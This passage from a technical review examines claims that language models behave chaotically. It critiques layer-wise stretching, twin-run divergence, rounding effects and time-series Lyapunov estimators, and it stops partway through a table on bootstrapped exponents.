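The experiment by Li and colleagues measures something narrower. They gave the sentence "Cats are animals" to a Qwen model with 40 layers, in which each token's vector has 5,120 coordinates. At layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, they changed one coordinate of one token's vector, either by 0.01 or by 1 percent of its value. They then ran the model for one more layer and computed, for each output coordinate, the logarithm of the ratio of its change to the original change. They labelled a coordinate divergent if the logarithm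 was positive and convergent if it was negative. Most coordinates were convergent in the shallow layers, while the deeper layers showed pronounced divergence, and they concluded that the deeper layers contain chaotic regions.

The experiment covers only one layer at a time, so it measures one-step stretching, which would not establish chaos even in a system that can be chaotic. The labels also depend on how widely a disturbance spreads. If a layer spreads a change in one coordinate evenly over all 5,120 coordinates of the vector, and the total length of the change stays the same, each coordinate receives about 1/72 of the original change and counts as convergent. Every coordinate would still count as convergent even if the total length of the change grew fiftyfold. The divergent labels are more reliable, because if any one coordinate changes by more than the original disturbance, the total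 length must have grown.

The labels also don't account for the growth of the residual stream. In the same model, Li and colleagues found that the length of the vectors grew by a factor of about 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and about 1.08 per layer from there to layer 38. A disturbance in the deeper layers that grows by 5 percent per layer therefore has an absolute rate of 0.05 but a relative rate of −0.03. The relative rate is often more useful because attention and the MLP both normalize the vector before using it.

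Changing a coordinate by 1 percent of its value instead of by 0.01 doesn't fix this, because the formula divides by the size of the initial change, so the result is the same for small changes. The correction has to compare the final disturbance with the final vector. This would lower the results more for the shallow layers than for the deep ones, so the contrast between them would remain, but some of the deep layers' positive values could turn negative.

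Li and colleagues also looked for sensitivity in the model's answers. At every layer, they set the 5 percent of output values closest to zero to exactly zero, and asked the model 11,528 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percent, even though the intervention is small. If the values followed a normal distribution, it would change each layer's output vector by only about 0.8 percent of its length.

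But the model received this change 40 times, once at each layer. If the 40 errors kept their relative size and added up, they would reach about 5 percent of the vector's length if their directions were random and 32 percent if they all pointed the same way, without any exponential growth. Even a system that contracts can accumulate errors. If it shrinks any existing error by a tenth at each step and then receives a new error of 0.05, the total error climbs towards 0.5, ten times the size of a single error. To test for sensitivity to initial conditions, a researcher would disturb the model once, at one layer, and check whether the disturbance grows at the same rate when it starts smaller.

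### Pythia before and after training

Farid measured layer-by-layer stretching with exact derivatives and corrected it for the growth of the residual stream. The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies saved throughout training, including the random weights at the start. Farid used eleven copies of Pythia-70M (6 layers) and six of Pythia-160M (12 layers).

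The state was the residual stream for all 16 tokens of a short text, which avoids the problem of treating one token's vector as complete. For each layer $\ell$, Farid estimated the largest singular value of the Jacobian, $\sigma_\ell$, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose. The relative exponent is then

$$\tilde\Lambda_\ell = \ln\sigma_\ell - \ln\frac{\|x^{\ell+1}\|}{\|x^\ell\|},$$

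where $x^\ell$ is the state entering the layer. A value of zero means that the most sensitive direction grows exactly as fast as the state. The results are averages over eight prompts.

At random initialization, every layer had a positive exponent. The values fell from 1.20 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last in Pythia-70M, and from 1.19 to 0.39 in Pythia-160M. Early in training, the deepest layers of Pythia-70M became less sensitive, and the last layer's exponent dropped to 0.22 at step 128. After that, all the layers became more sensitive, and the average exponent was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. By then, a typical layer amplified its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times as much as it amplified the state, up from about twice as much before training.

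The exponent for the whole stack changed much less. Farid computed it from the product of all the layer Jacobians and divided by the number of layers. In Pythia-70M, it reached its final range within the first 3 percent of training, while the single-layer exponents kept rising. Farid explains the difference with a measure of coherence, $\kappa$, which is the logarithm of the stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of the layers' largest singular values. It equals 1 when each layer's most stretched output is in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For the two alternating matrices above, $\kappa$ is 1, and for two steps of $J$ alone, it is −0.33. In both Pythia models, coherence fell during training, so the extra stretching in one layer increasingly went in directions that the next layer stretched less.

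| Average over prompts | 70M, random weights | 70M, trained | 160M, random weights | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, relative to the state | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Whole stack per layer, absolute | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Whole stack per layer, relative (calculated) | 0.32 | about 0.3 | 0.17 | about 0.1 |

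The last row is a calculation from Farid's averages that removes the growth of the residual stream from the whole-stack exponent in the second row. For untrained Pythia-70M, dividing the whole-stack exponent of 0.87 by the coherence of 0.67 gives an average absolute exponent of 1.30 for single layers. The average relative exponent is 0.75, so the state grew at a rate of 0.55 per layer. Subtracting that from 0.87 leaves 0.32. Rounding makes the figures for the trained models uncertain by roughly 0.1, but they show no sign that training made the full pass more sensitive relative to the state.

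One could therefore use the same experiment to argue that training makes a model much less stable or that it hardly affects stability, depending on whether one quotes single layers or the whole stack. The whole stack is the relevant measure for a claim about how a disturbance travels through the model. Both models are small and the texts were very short, so the pattern may not hold for larger models or longer texts.

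### What random weights already produce

Positive exponents in untrained networks are no surprise. Farid summarizes a theory that Poole and colleagues, and Schoenholz and colleagues, published in 2016 for wide networks with random weights and no attention. It follows two nearly identical inputs through the layers and calculates whether they become more or less alike. The answer depends on

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{Q^*}\,G)^2\big].$$

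Here $\sigma_w^2$ sets the variance of the weights, $\phi$ is the function that each unit applies to its input, $Q^*$ is the typical squared size of that input after many layers, and $G$ is a standard normal random variable. Large weights push the two inputs apart, while the flat parts of $\phi$ bring them back together. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between the inputs by $\chi_1$ on average. If $\chi_1$ is 1.44, the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, which is a growth rate of $\ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$.

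In this theory, values below 1 are the ordered phase and values above 1 are the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that very deep networks train well only near the boundary, since elsewhere the differences between inputs quickly fade or explode. So another explanation for a trained network being near the edge of chaos is that its designers may have started it there to make it trainable.

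Clark studies a random network that applies the same rule at every step, so its Lyapunov exponents are well defined. In the simplest version, the rule is $x_{t+1} = W\tanh(x_t)$, where $W$ is a random matrix whose entries have variance $g^2/N$ and $N$ is the number of units. In very large networks, all activity dies out if $g$ is below 1, and the network is chaotic if $g$ is above 1. The number of positive exponents grows in proportion to the number of units. The network is untrained and has no task, so a positive exponent is not a sign of reasoning, even when it is computed correctly in a system that meets every condition.

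Random-matrix theory also predicts how much one-step rates overstate long-run growth. A large random matrix of this kind changes the length of a typical vector by a factor of $g$, but its norm is about $2g$, because the norm measures the largest stretch in any direction. With $g = 0.8$, the activity in Clark's network dies out, with a long-run growth rate of $\ln 0.8$, or −0.22 per step, but the one-step rate near the silent state is $\ln 1.6$, or 0.47.

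The same calculation gives a rough baseline for Pythia. For one random matrix, the relative exponent is $\ln 2g - \ln g = \ln 2$, or 0.69, whatever the value of $g$. For a product of independent random matrices, the relative exponent per layer is 0.24 with 6 layers and 0.15 with 12. The untrained 6-layer and 12-layer Pythia models averaged 0.75 and 0.59 for single layers, and 0.32 and 0.17 for the whole stack. A transformer also has residual connections, attention and normalization, so some of this agreement may be coincidence. But positive values of this size don't require learned structure, since the untrained models have them.

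The trained layers' values exceed 2, well beyond this baseline, and Farid's measurements at initialization show that they came from training. Li and colleagues report no such comparison for their model. Their contrast between shallow and deep layers may still be a result of training, since sensitivity in the untrained Pythia models fell with depth instead of rising. However, the positive values in the deep layers could have been present before training.

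## Divergence between two runs that start almost the same

Ordinary text generation isn't smooth, because the model picks a whole token at each step, so researchers can't use exact derivatives to measure its sensitivity. Instead, they usually run the model twice from almost the same starting point and measure how far apart the runs get. This is easy to do, but it can give a positive growth rate even when nothing in the system grows exponentially.

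### The twin-run method

Once the system has settled, the researcher copies its state, shifts the copy by a small offset, runs both, and records the distance between them at every step. If the distance grows as $d_t = d_0 e^{\lambda t}$, its logarithm rises in a straight line with slope $\lambda$. The researcher can estimate $\lambda$ by fitting a line to the steps before the distance saturates. In the logistic map example, there were only about 20 such steps.

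Rescaling avoids this limit. After every step, the researcher records the logarithm of the factor by which the distance grew, then moves the second copy towards the first until they are as close as at the start. If a gap of 0.000001 grows to 0.0000013, they record $\ln 1.3 \approx 0.26$ and shrink the gap to 0.000001 again. The average of these logarithms over a long run estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent.

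In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones applied the rescaled version to the soft-token map, with an offset of 0.000001, 300 discarded steps and 300 measured steps. The results agreed with exponents from exact derivatives to within 0.0041 at 448 combinations of temperature and steering strength, so the method is accurate on systems that suit it.

A straight-line fit assumes that the distance is measured between complete states, that it grows fairly steadily, and that only the offset separates the runs. It also requires a gap small enough for the rule to act on it linearly, so that halving the offset halves the distance at every later step. Ordinary text generation violates all four assumptions to some degree.

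### Two runs of a reasoning model

Jaca and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. Their prompts asked for long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They added a random perturbation with a total norm of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to each prompt's embeddings and generated answers with greedy decoding. They compared the last-layer vectors of the two runs over sliding windows of 16 tokens, because distances between single vectors were noisy.

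About 90 percent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs chose identical tokens, and the distance stayed small or shrank, which makes the finite-time exponent negative. Then one run chose a different token, the distance jumped, and the two answers soon had little in common. An exponential curve generally fitted these distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of the largest exponent.

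They still interpret the jumps as strong sensitivity to initial conditions, of the kind they would expect from a chaotic system with discrete states. They argue that attention amplifies the hidden difference until it is large enough to change a token, and they support this with a test that limits how far back attention can reach. The distances they measured before the jump don't show this amplification, but it could still be happening in parts of the state that the last-layer vectors leave out.

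### Why a changed token is not exponential growth

Under exponential growth, halving the initial perturbation halves the gap at every later step until saturation. When a perturbation changes a token, however, the gap jumps by an amount that depends on the two competing tokens and hardly at all on the initial gap. A smaller perturbation either puts the same new token into the context, which causes practically the same jump, or leaves the token unchanged.

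A line fitted to such a jump will still have a positive slope. Suppose the distance is 0.001 for the first 100 tokens and 0.5 after that. The table shows the result of fitting a line to the logarithm of the distance, starting from the first token.

| Tokens included in the fit | Fitted slope per token | Share of variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.047 | 0.75 |
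| 400 | 0.017 | 0.56 |

Nothing in this example grows exponentially. The slope depends on the height of the jump, the length of the window and where the jump falls within it. A reader could easily mistake an $R^2$ of 0.75 for a decent fit.

Because the fits were poor, Jaca and colleagues also recorded the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens until the two runs first choose different ones. They take a shorter time to mean a more chaotic model. But the time may be short simply because the text soon reaches a near tie, where the two highest logits are almost equal and a tiny change swaps their order.

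These explanations predict different effects from shrinking the perturbation. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.1, a perturbation ten times smaller needs only $\ln 10/0.1$, or about 23, extra tokens to reach the same size. If the perturbation doesn't grow, the runs diverge only at a tie ten times closer, and such ties are about ten times rarer.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports how often the top two logits nearly tie. In 32,640 predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap between them was below 0.05 in 4.3 percent of cases and between 0.05 and 0.1 in another 3.5 percent. At that density, a perturbation that shifts the gap by 0.01 in a random direction would change about one token in 230. A shift of 0.001 would change about one in 2,300, so the average wait for the first divergence would be about 2,100 tokens longer instead of 23. Measuring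 this wait over a wide range of perturbation sizes would therefore show which explanation is right.

### Distance measures and windows

Jaca and colleagues found the same overall pattern with several distance measures and concluded that it reflects the model's own dynamics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because any sensible distance increases once two texts diverge. The measures differed in the shape of the increase, which is what matters for an exponent. Some showed an abrupt step at the first differing token, and others showed a gradual rise.

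Averaging over windows can by itself make the distance between two runs rise gradually. The study had an option to average the vectors in each window before comparing them. Suppose that all vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and that the two runs share every vector before the changed token and none from that token on. With 16-token windows, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the averages) is then 1/16 at the changed token, 2/16 at the next one, and so on up to 1. Its logarithm rises by an average of 0.18 per token, which looks like an exponent. With 32-token windows, the average rise would be 0.11. Jaca and colleagues report that their results were robust to windows of 8 and 32 tokens, but this applies more naturally to the overall pattern than to a fitted rate.

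Cosine distance also doubles the estimate of a genuine exponent, because it is about $\theta^2/2$ for a small angle $\theta$. When the angle grows tenfold, the distance grows a hundredfold, so a line fitted to its logarithm has twice the slope that ordinary distance would give.

The team also compared embeddings of the generated sentences and found a smoother separation. These embeddings depend only on the text, so the distance between two identical sentences is zero even if the activations that produced them differ. A smooth curve therefore describes how two texts drift apart once they differ, and can't show how a tiny difference inside the model grew.

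### When the offset is smaller than the rounding error

Computers round the numbers they store. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0005 apart in float16 and about 0.004 apart in bfloat16, which gives up some precision for a wider range. They are about 0.00000006 apart in float32 and about $10^{-16}$ apart in float64. Two runs that differ slightly also round differently, which adds a further difference between them. If the starting offset is smaller than this added difference, the researcher measures rounding instead of the model's dynamics.

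Jones gives a rule of thumb for the rescaled method:

$$\text{estimate} \approx \max\left\{\lambda,\ \ln\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the true exponent, $\varepsilon$ is the offset and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each run, both relative to the size of the state. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ comes from combining the independent errors of two runs. With noise of 0.0005 and an offset of 0.000001, rounding widens the gap about 707 times in a single step, so the estimate is $\ln 707$, or about 6.6 per step. This recurs after every rescaling, so even a strongly stable system would appear highly chaotic.

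Without rescaling, the false jump happens only once, but it still adds about 0.33 to a growth rate measured over 20 steps. In float64, with noise of about $10^{-16}$ and the same offset, the rounding term is −23, so it can't be mistaken for chaos.

Repeating the measurement with a different offset is a simple way to check whether an exponent is real. Making the offset ten times smaller raises a false exponent by 2.3 and leaves a real one unchanged. Jones got falsely positive exponents in early runs of models with about 70 billion parameters because one normalization step ran in single precision (float32). The 2.3 figure is only a guide, because rounding can also erase a small difference completely.

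Both effects appear in a single pass through a model. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, perturbed the input of Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in float32. The smallest perturbations left the output exactly the same. Somewhat larger ones caused rounding errors that dominated the result, and only still larger ones revealed the model's true sensitivity. In one direction the true amplification was 615, but a single measurement with a tiny offset gave more than 900. Averaging 100 runs with small random disturbances gave an estimate of about 600.

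Islam and colleagues call the middle range of perturbation sizes chaotic. That range shifts to smaller perturbations when the computer uses more precise numbers, so its position depends on the number format as well as the model. "Chaotic" here doesn't imply a positive Lyapunov exponent, since no measurement on a single pass does.

Jaca and colleagues report a float16 rounding floor of about 0.0005 and say that the perturbation has to exceed it. Taken at face value, the two perturbation sizes they list for their experiments, 0.00035 and 0.0004, are both too small.

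The floor and the perturbation aren't quite comparable, because the floor is the spacing between individual activation values and the perturbation is a norm over the whole prompt. For a prompt of 50 tokens, the perturbation is spread over 76,800 numbers, so each changes by only about 0.0000014. Float16 numbers are more finely spaced near zero, but around 0.02 they are 0.000015 apart. If the program stores the embeddings in float16, an entry of that size would round back to its old value. Part of the perturbation may therefore vanish before the first layer, and rounding inside the network may outweigh the rest.

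Jaca and colleagues have some supporting evidence. When they followed perturbations through the layers, the response was proportional to their size until it reached the floor. But that test perturbed a single token, which concentrates the change in 1,536 numbers. Repeating the divergence experiment in float32 would be a better check. Running the unperturbed prompt twice would not help, because the same operations in the same order round identically, so the distance would be exactly zero.

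### Runs that differ only in rounding

Engineers have also been studying rounding differences because users often get different answers to the same prompt, even with greedy decoding. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the explanation that He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab gave in 2025. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processor adds numbers.

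Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding either small number to 1 first gives 1, and adding the other still gives 1.

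Changing the batch size is therefore a twin-run experiment with a very small perturbation, although rounding adds a new perturbation at every step. Yuan and colleagues measured the first-divergence time, which they call the "divergence index". They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a larger relative of the model that Jaca and colleagues used, on mathematics problems with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The answers diverged at some point on more than 90 percent of the problems in bfloat16, but on only 2.2 percent in float32.

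Such a large difference is hard to explain with chaos. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical rounding noise in the gap between the top two logits was 0.084 in bfloat16 and 0.000012 in float32, about 7,000 times smaller. If small differences grew with an exponent of 0.1 per token, this reduction would delay divergence by only about 89 tokens. Yet almost none of the answers that Yuan and colleagues collected diverged in float32, although they could run to 32,768 tokens. A much smaller exponent, such as 0.001, would be harder to rule out.

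Near ties explain the result better. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed only the batch size in a float16 test, 62 predicted tokens changed, all at steps where the logit gap was below 0.05. They also found that at some text lengths, changing the batch size caused no rounding differences. A researcher who measures the noise at one of those lengths could wrongly conclude that there is none.

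Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, looked for hidden growth more directly by comparing the key-value cache of a batched run with that of a reference run. The cache holds the vectors that attention reads from earlier tokens, so it contains much of the information that a single last-layer vector leaves out. In all five models they tested, the final-layer deviation stayed flat until the first changed token and then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82. An exponent of 0.1 per token would have multiplied the deviation by about 22,000 over 100 tokens.

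They also corrected the cache in four models, but only at the positions where a token had changed, leaving the small errors everywhere else. An average of one to two corrections per answer was enough to make the whole text match the reference. If the remaining errors had been growing exponentially, these corrections should not have been enough.

Near ties do not explain every changed token. In the DeepSeek model that Chu and colleagues tested, about 10 percent of the changes involved a token ranked outside the top 50.

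Once a token has changed, the texts separate quickly. Gond and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 350 requests, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretches of matching text. The texts can separate this quickly even if the tiny difference that changed the token had not grown beforehand.

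### The same test on a chaotic loop

Jones changed the batch layout for the soft-token map, where the exponent is well defined. The test used float64 and covered 192 settings labelled chaotic and 192 labelled periodic, all in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each loop ran twice from the same start, the second time in a batch twice as large. The text (the sequence of most probable tokens) diverged between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones.

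The timing also matched the theory. An initial rounding difference $d_1$ should reach 1 percent of the size of the state after about $\ln(0.01/d_1)/\lambda$ steps, which is about 100 steps for $d_1 = 10^{-15}$ and an exponent $\lambda$ of 0.3. In the 190 chaotic loops that separated this far, the median ratio of observed to predicted time was 0.91. When Jones kept the batch layout the same, the runs were identical to the last bit, which confirms that the layout caused the differences.

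In these loops, extra precision only delays the separation, and even float64 rounding eventually changes the text. In the experiments on ordinary generation, however, switching to float32 almost eliminated divergence. This difference in the effect of precision is more informative than divergence itself, which happens in both systems.

The test needs high precision. In bfloat16, the two runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones. Two runs of a periodic loop can also separate if a disturbance pushes one of them towards a different attractor. When Jones added displacements of a billionth or more, more than 10 percent of the periodic loops separated this way, exceeding the limit set before the experiment.

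### Chaos that eventually stops

Even a correctly measured positive growth rate may describe only a transient. Jones took a random sample of 192 settings labelled chaotic from each of two maps and ran them for 100,000 steps. In one map 16 of them settled into a repeating cycle, and in the other 49 did. These had been long transients, lasting from 600 to 97,500 steps. The rest had not settled by the end of the run.

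More precise arithmetic or exact derivatives would not have corrected these labels, because nearby trajectories do separate during a chaotic transient. Only a longer run can show that the system later settles. One loop took 97,500 steps to settle, so some of those that had not settled by 100,000 might still do so. A generated answer of a few thousand tokens is far shorter than these runs. Ordinary generation also has no settled state to reach, because the context keeps growing, so a growth rate measured there describes only the stretch of text it came from.

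## Exponents estimated from a single recorded sequence

A cardiologist can't restart a patient's heart from almost the same state, so the twin-run method won't work on heartbeats. But if the system returns close to an earlier state during a long recording, the stretches after each visit can serve as two runs that started close together. Physicists built several estimators on this idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and anyone can apply them to saved activations. However, they return a number for any sequence, including one in which no gap grows exponentially.

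Many recordings contain only one quantity, such as the time between heartbeats. The analyst then builds each state from several successive values, a technique called delay embedding. With three values per state and a delay of one step, the states are $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$, $(s_2, s_3, s_4)$ and so on.

### Following one pair at a time

Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985), in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, published the first general algorithm for experimental data. For the largest exponent, it works as follows:

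1. Take the first state in the recording and find its nearest neighbour among the states at least one average cycle away in time. Call the distance $L$.
2. Follow both states forward for a set number of steps and measure the new distance, $L'$.
3. Keep the first trajectory, but replace the neighbour with another recorded state that is close to it and lies in nearly the same direction.
4. Repeat to the end of the recording, add up the values of $\ln(L'/L)$ and divide by the total time.

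Step 3 serves the same purpose as rescaling in the twin-run method. The recording rarely contains a state in exactly the right place, so each replacement turns the gap slightly away from the direction that grows fastest. For the Lorenz system, Wolf and colleagues calculated that a turn of about 19 degrees once per orbit causes an error of about 10 percent in the exponent.

The analyst has to choose the number of values per state, the delay, the time between replacements, and the smallest and largest distances to allow. Wolf and colleagues advise varying each choice and checking that the estimate stays about the same. The estimate did stay about the same for the Rössler system, a three-variable chaotic model, with 8,192 points covering 135 orbits. However, Schreiber points out in *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* that algorithms of this generation assume that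 gaps grow exponentially, without checking that they do.

### Averaging over many pairs

Rosenstein, Collins and De Luca in 1993, and Kantz in 1994, published similar algorithms that let the analyst see the growth before fitting anything. Kantz's version has four steps:

1. Pick many reference states from the recording.
2. For each one, collect all the other states within a radius $\varepsilon$, leaving out those that are close to it in time.
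3. Follow every pair for $k$ steps, average the distances around each reference state, take the logarithm, and average these logarithms over all reference states.
4. Plot the result against $k$, and accept the slope as an exponent only if the plot is reasonably straight over a range of distances.

In the form that Schreiber gives, the plotted quantity is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{n \in W} \ln\left(\frac{1}{|U_n|}\sum_{j \in U_n} |s_{n+k} - s_{j+k}|\right),$$

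where $W$ is the set of reference states and $U_n$ the set of neighbours of state $n$. Rosenstein's version follows only the single nearest neighbour of each state, so it needs no radius. The remaining choices can all go wrong in two directions:

| Choice | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Values per state | Different states look alike, and such pairs fly apart at once | Noise fills the extra dimensions and close neighbours become scarce |
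| Delay | The values in a state are nearly equal | The values have lost their connection |
| Radius | Too few neighbours, or mostly measurement noise | The gap starts close to saturation |
| Excluded time window | The "neighbours" are the next few points of the same stretch | Few neighbours remain |
| Number of steps in the fit | An initial jump dominates the slope | Saturation flattens the slope |

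Kugiumtzis, Lillekjendlie and Christophersen (1995), in *Chaotic time series Part I*, describe several rules for choosing the delay and the number of values, such as taking the delay at which the autocorrelation first reaches zero, but add that the final choice is often subjective. The program lyap_k, which runs Kantz's algorithm, builds states from two successive values by default, according to the manual page *Description of the program*. Anyone who accepts this default assumes that two values are enough to determine the system's state.

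### Fitting a model and differentiating it

A different approach is to learn the system's rule from the recording. The analyst fits a function that predicts the next value from the last few, differentiates it at every point of the recording, and multiplies the resulting Jacobian matrices in time order, as one would for a known system. Ellner, Gallant and colleagues (1991), in *Convergence Rates and Data Requirements for Jacobian-Based Estimates of Lyapunov Exponents*, showed that an exponent estimated this way converges to the true one as the recording gets longer, even if small random shocks disturb the system.

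*DChaos* (Sandubete and Escot, 2021) provides software that fits a small neural network for this purpose. In its example, the recording is 1,000 values of the logistic map $4x(1-x)$. The program tries states of one to four values and correctly selects one value. At the first point, where $x$ is 0.7467, the map's true slope is −1.973 and the network's is −1.970.

The method measures how much the fitted function stretches or shrinks gaps, and it treats whatever the function can't predict as noise. If the values are independent random numbers, the best prediction is always their mean, so a well-fitted function has slopes close to zero and the exponent is far below zero. The neighbour methods give a positive exponent for the same data.

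### Why pure noise gives a positive exponent

The analyst chooses two states because they are unusually close. Unless something keeps them close, the distance between them will be more typical a few steps later, so the average logarithm of the distance will rise.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for 1,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution, with three successive values per state. The 998 states form a cloud in three dimensions, with a density of about 63 points per unit of volume at the centre and less further out. If the cloud is roughly uniform around each point, the average logarithm of the distance $r$ to the nearest neighbour is

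$$\overline{\ln r} \approx \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{3}{2} - 0.577 - \ln\frac{4\pi \cdot 63.4}{3}\right) \approx -1.55.$$

The $3/2$ accounts for the thinning of the cloud away from the centre, and 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from averaging the logarithm of a random distance. A typical nearest neighbour is therefore about 0.21 away. For two states picked at random, the average logarithm is 0.71, which corresponds to a distance of about 2.0. (Ordinary averages of the distances are somewhat larger, about 0.25 and 2.3, but the estimator averages logarithms.)

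One step after a match, two of the three values in each state are still values that matched, so the distance reaches its ordinary level only after three steps:

| Steps after the match | Average log distance | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.55 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 3 or more | 0.71 | 2.0 |

The curve rises by 2.26 in three steps, which gives a false exponent of 0.75 per step. A line fitted to the four points has a slope of 0.73 and explains 89 percent of the variance. Yet the values are independent of each other, so the sequence has no dynamics. For the same reason, excluding neighbours that are close in time makes no difference. The problem is easier to spot in Schreiber's form of the plot. It compares only the newest values, so the curve rises only in the first step and is flat afterwards.

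The same calculation for other settings shows how the false exponent depends on the analyst's choices:

| Values per state | Recording of 1,000 values | Recording of 10,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

More data makes the false exponent larger, because the nearest neighbour is closer and the distance has further to rise. A simple check is therefore to see whether the estimate keeps growing as the recording gets longer, which a real exponent should not do. The review *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) recommends the popular rule of raising the number of values until the estimate stabilizes. This rule is less helpful because the false exponent also changes less and less with each added value, so an analyst could easily believe it had stabilized.

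Wolf's algorithm has the same bias, because it selects a new close neighbour at every replacement. *Chaos in Fractionally Integrated Generalized Autoregressive Conditional Heteroskedastic Processes* (2016) applied it to series from an economic model of changing price volatility. Random shocks drive this model at every step. The exponents were positive at every setting of the model's memory parameter, and the paper interprets them as a sign of chaos. Selection alone would make them positive, so they can't distinguish chaos from the model's built-in randomness.

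Noise can also lower an estimate. When Wolf and colleagues added enough noise to the Hénon map, a two-variable chaotic system, their algorithm underestimated the exponent because the noise increased the starting distances but hardly changed the final ones. An analyst who doesn't know how much of a recording is noise therefore can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

### Correlation, drift and short recordings

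Successive values in most recordings resemble each other, so the nearest neighbour of a state is often the state just before or after it. These two follow each other along the same path at a nearly constant distance, so including them pulls the estimated exponent towards zero. The remedy is to exclude pairs of states that fall within a chosen time window of each other. Schreiber recommends a generous window because it discards little data. In a recording of 1,000 states, ignoring every pair less than 50 steps apart removes only about 10 percent of the pairs. He also warns that a window equal to the autocorrelation's decay time is often too short.

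Correlated noise can also imitate gradual exponential growth, and the window doesn't prevent this. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh random shock. If two copies of this system receive the same shocks, the gap between them shrinks by a tenth at every step, so the exponent is $\ln 0.9$, or −0.105. But two similar moments in one recording are followed by different shocks. If the starting gap is tiny, the typical distance after $k$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{1-0.81^k}$. After an initial jump, the logarithm of this distance rises by an average of 0.15 per step between steps 1 and 5, then slowly levels off. This looks like a modest positive exponent followed by saturation, although the system is stable. The model-fitting method handles this case well because a fitted slope close to 0.9 gives the correct negative exponent.

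Drift is a problem because these methods need the rule and the range of states to stay the same throughout the recording. If the values slowly rise, a state's only close neighbours are those recorded at about the same time, and the excluded window removes them. The nearest remaining states are those just outside the window, and their distance depends mostly on the drift.

In a short recording, even the nearest neighbours are far apart. On an attractor of dimension $D$, the nearest of 1,000 points is typically at a distance of about $1000^{-1/D}$ times the attractor's size. That is about 1/32 of its size in two dimensions and about half in ten. In ten dimensions, the distance can therefore only double before it saturates. If the true exponent is 0.1 per step, doubling takes about seven steps, and only those steps can be used for the fit.

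The resulting error can be large even in a clean simulation. *PIDM-DP* (2026), which reconstructs chaotic systems from sparse measurements, applied Rosenstein's algorithm to 1,000 steps of the Lorenz system and got an estimate of 0.573, while the true exponent is 0.906. The paper attributes the difference to a systematic bias of the estimator at this length.

Sometimes the plot shows that there is no exponent to report. Schreiber applied Kantz's method to 2,000 intervals between a healthy person's heartbeats, with each state made up of two to ten intervals. Nearby trajectories separated quickly and the distance between them soon levelled off, but none of the curves had a convincing straight part. Any fitted slope would have depended strongly on the settings, so Schreiber did not report an exponent, although an algorithm that returns only a number would have given a positive one.

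### How uncertain the estimate is

The standard error of the fitted line is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the exponent. Each point on the curve averages the same pairs of states, one step later than the point before, so the points are not independent. The standard error also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of neighbours and the number of values per state. According to Sandubete and Escot, nobody can derive the sampling distribution of the neighbour-based estimators, even for very long recordings, so there is no formal test for them.

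For the model-fitting method, Shintani and Linton showed in 2004 that when the fitted model is a neural network, the estimated exponent approximately follows a normal distribution in long recordings, and they gave a formula for its variance. This allows a test, which *DChaos* includes, but its null hypothesis is that the system *is* chaotic. For example, an estimate of −0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 gives a test statistic of −1, but rejecting chaos at the 5 percent level requires a statistic below −1.645. The test will therefore often fail to reject chaos when the recording is short and noisy, and a careless reader may take that as evidence of chaos.

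Bootstrapping is a common way to get error bars without a formula. The analyst draws many random samples from the data, recomputes the statistic for each one, and uses the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Ziehmann, Smith and Kurths (1999), in *The bootstrap and Lyapunov exponents in deterministic chaos*, showed that this fails if one resamples Jacobians, because the exponent depends on their order. They used exact Jacobians and runs of 65,536 steps, from three starting points for each map:

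| System | Exponents with Jacobians in order | Exponents after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hénon map | 0.419 to 0.421 | 0.434 to 0.440 |
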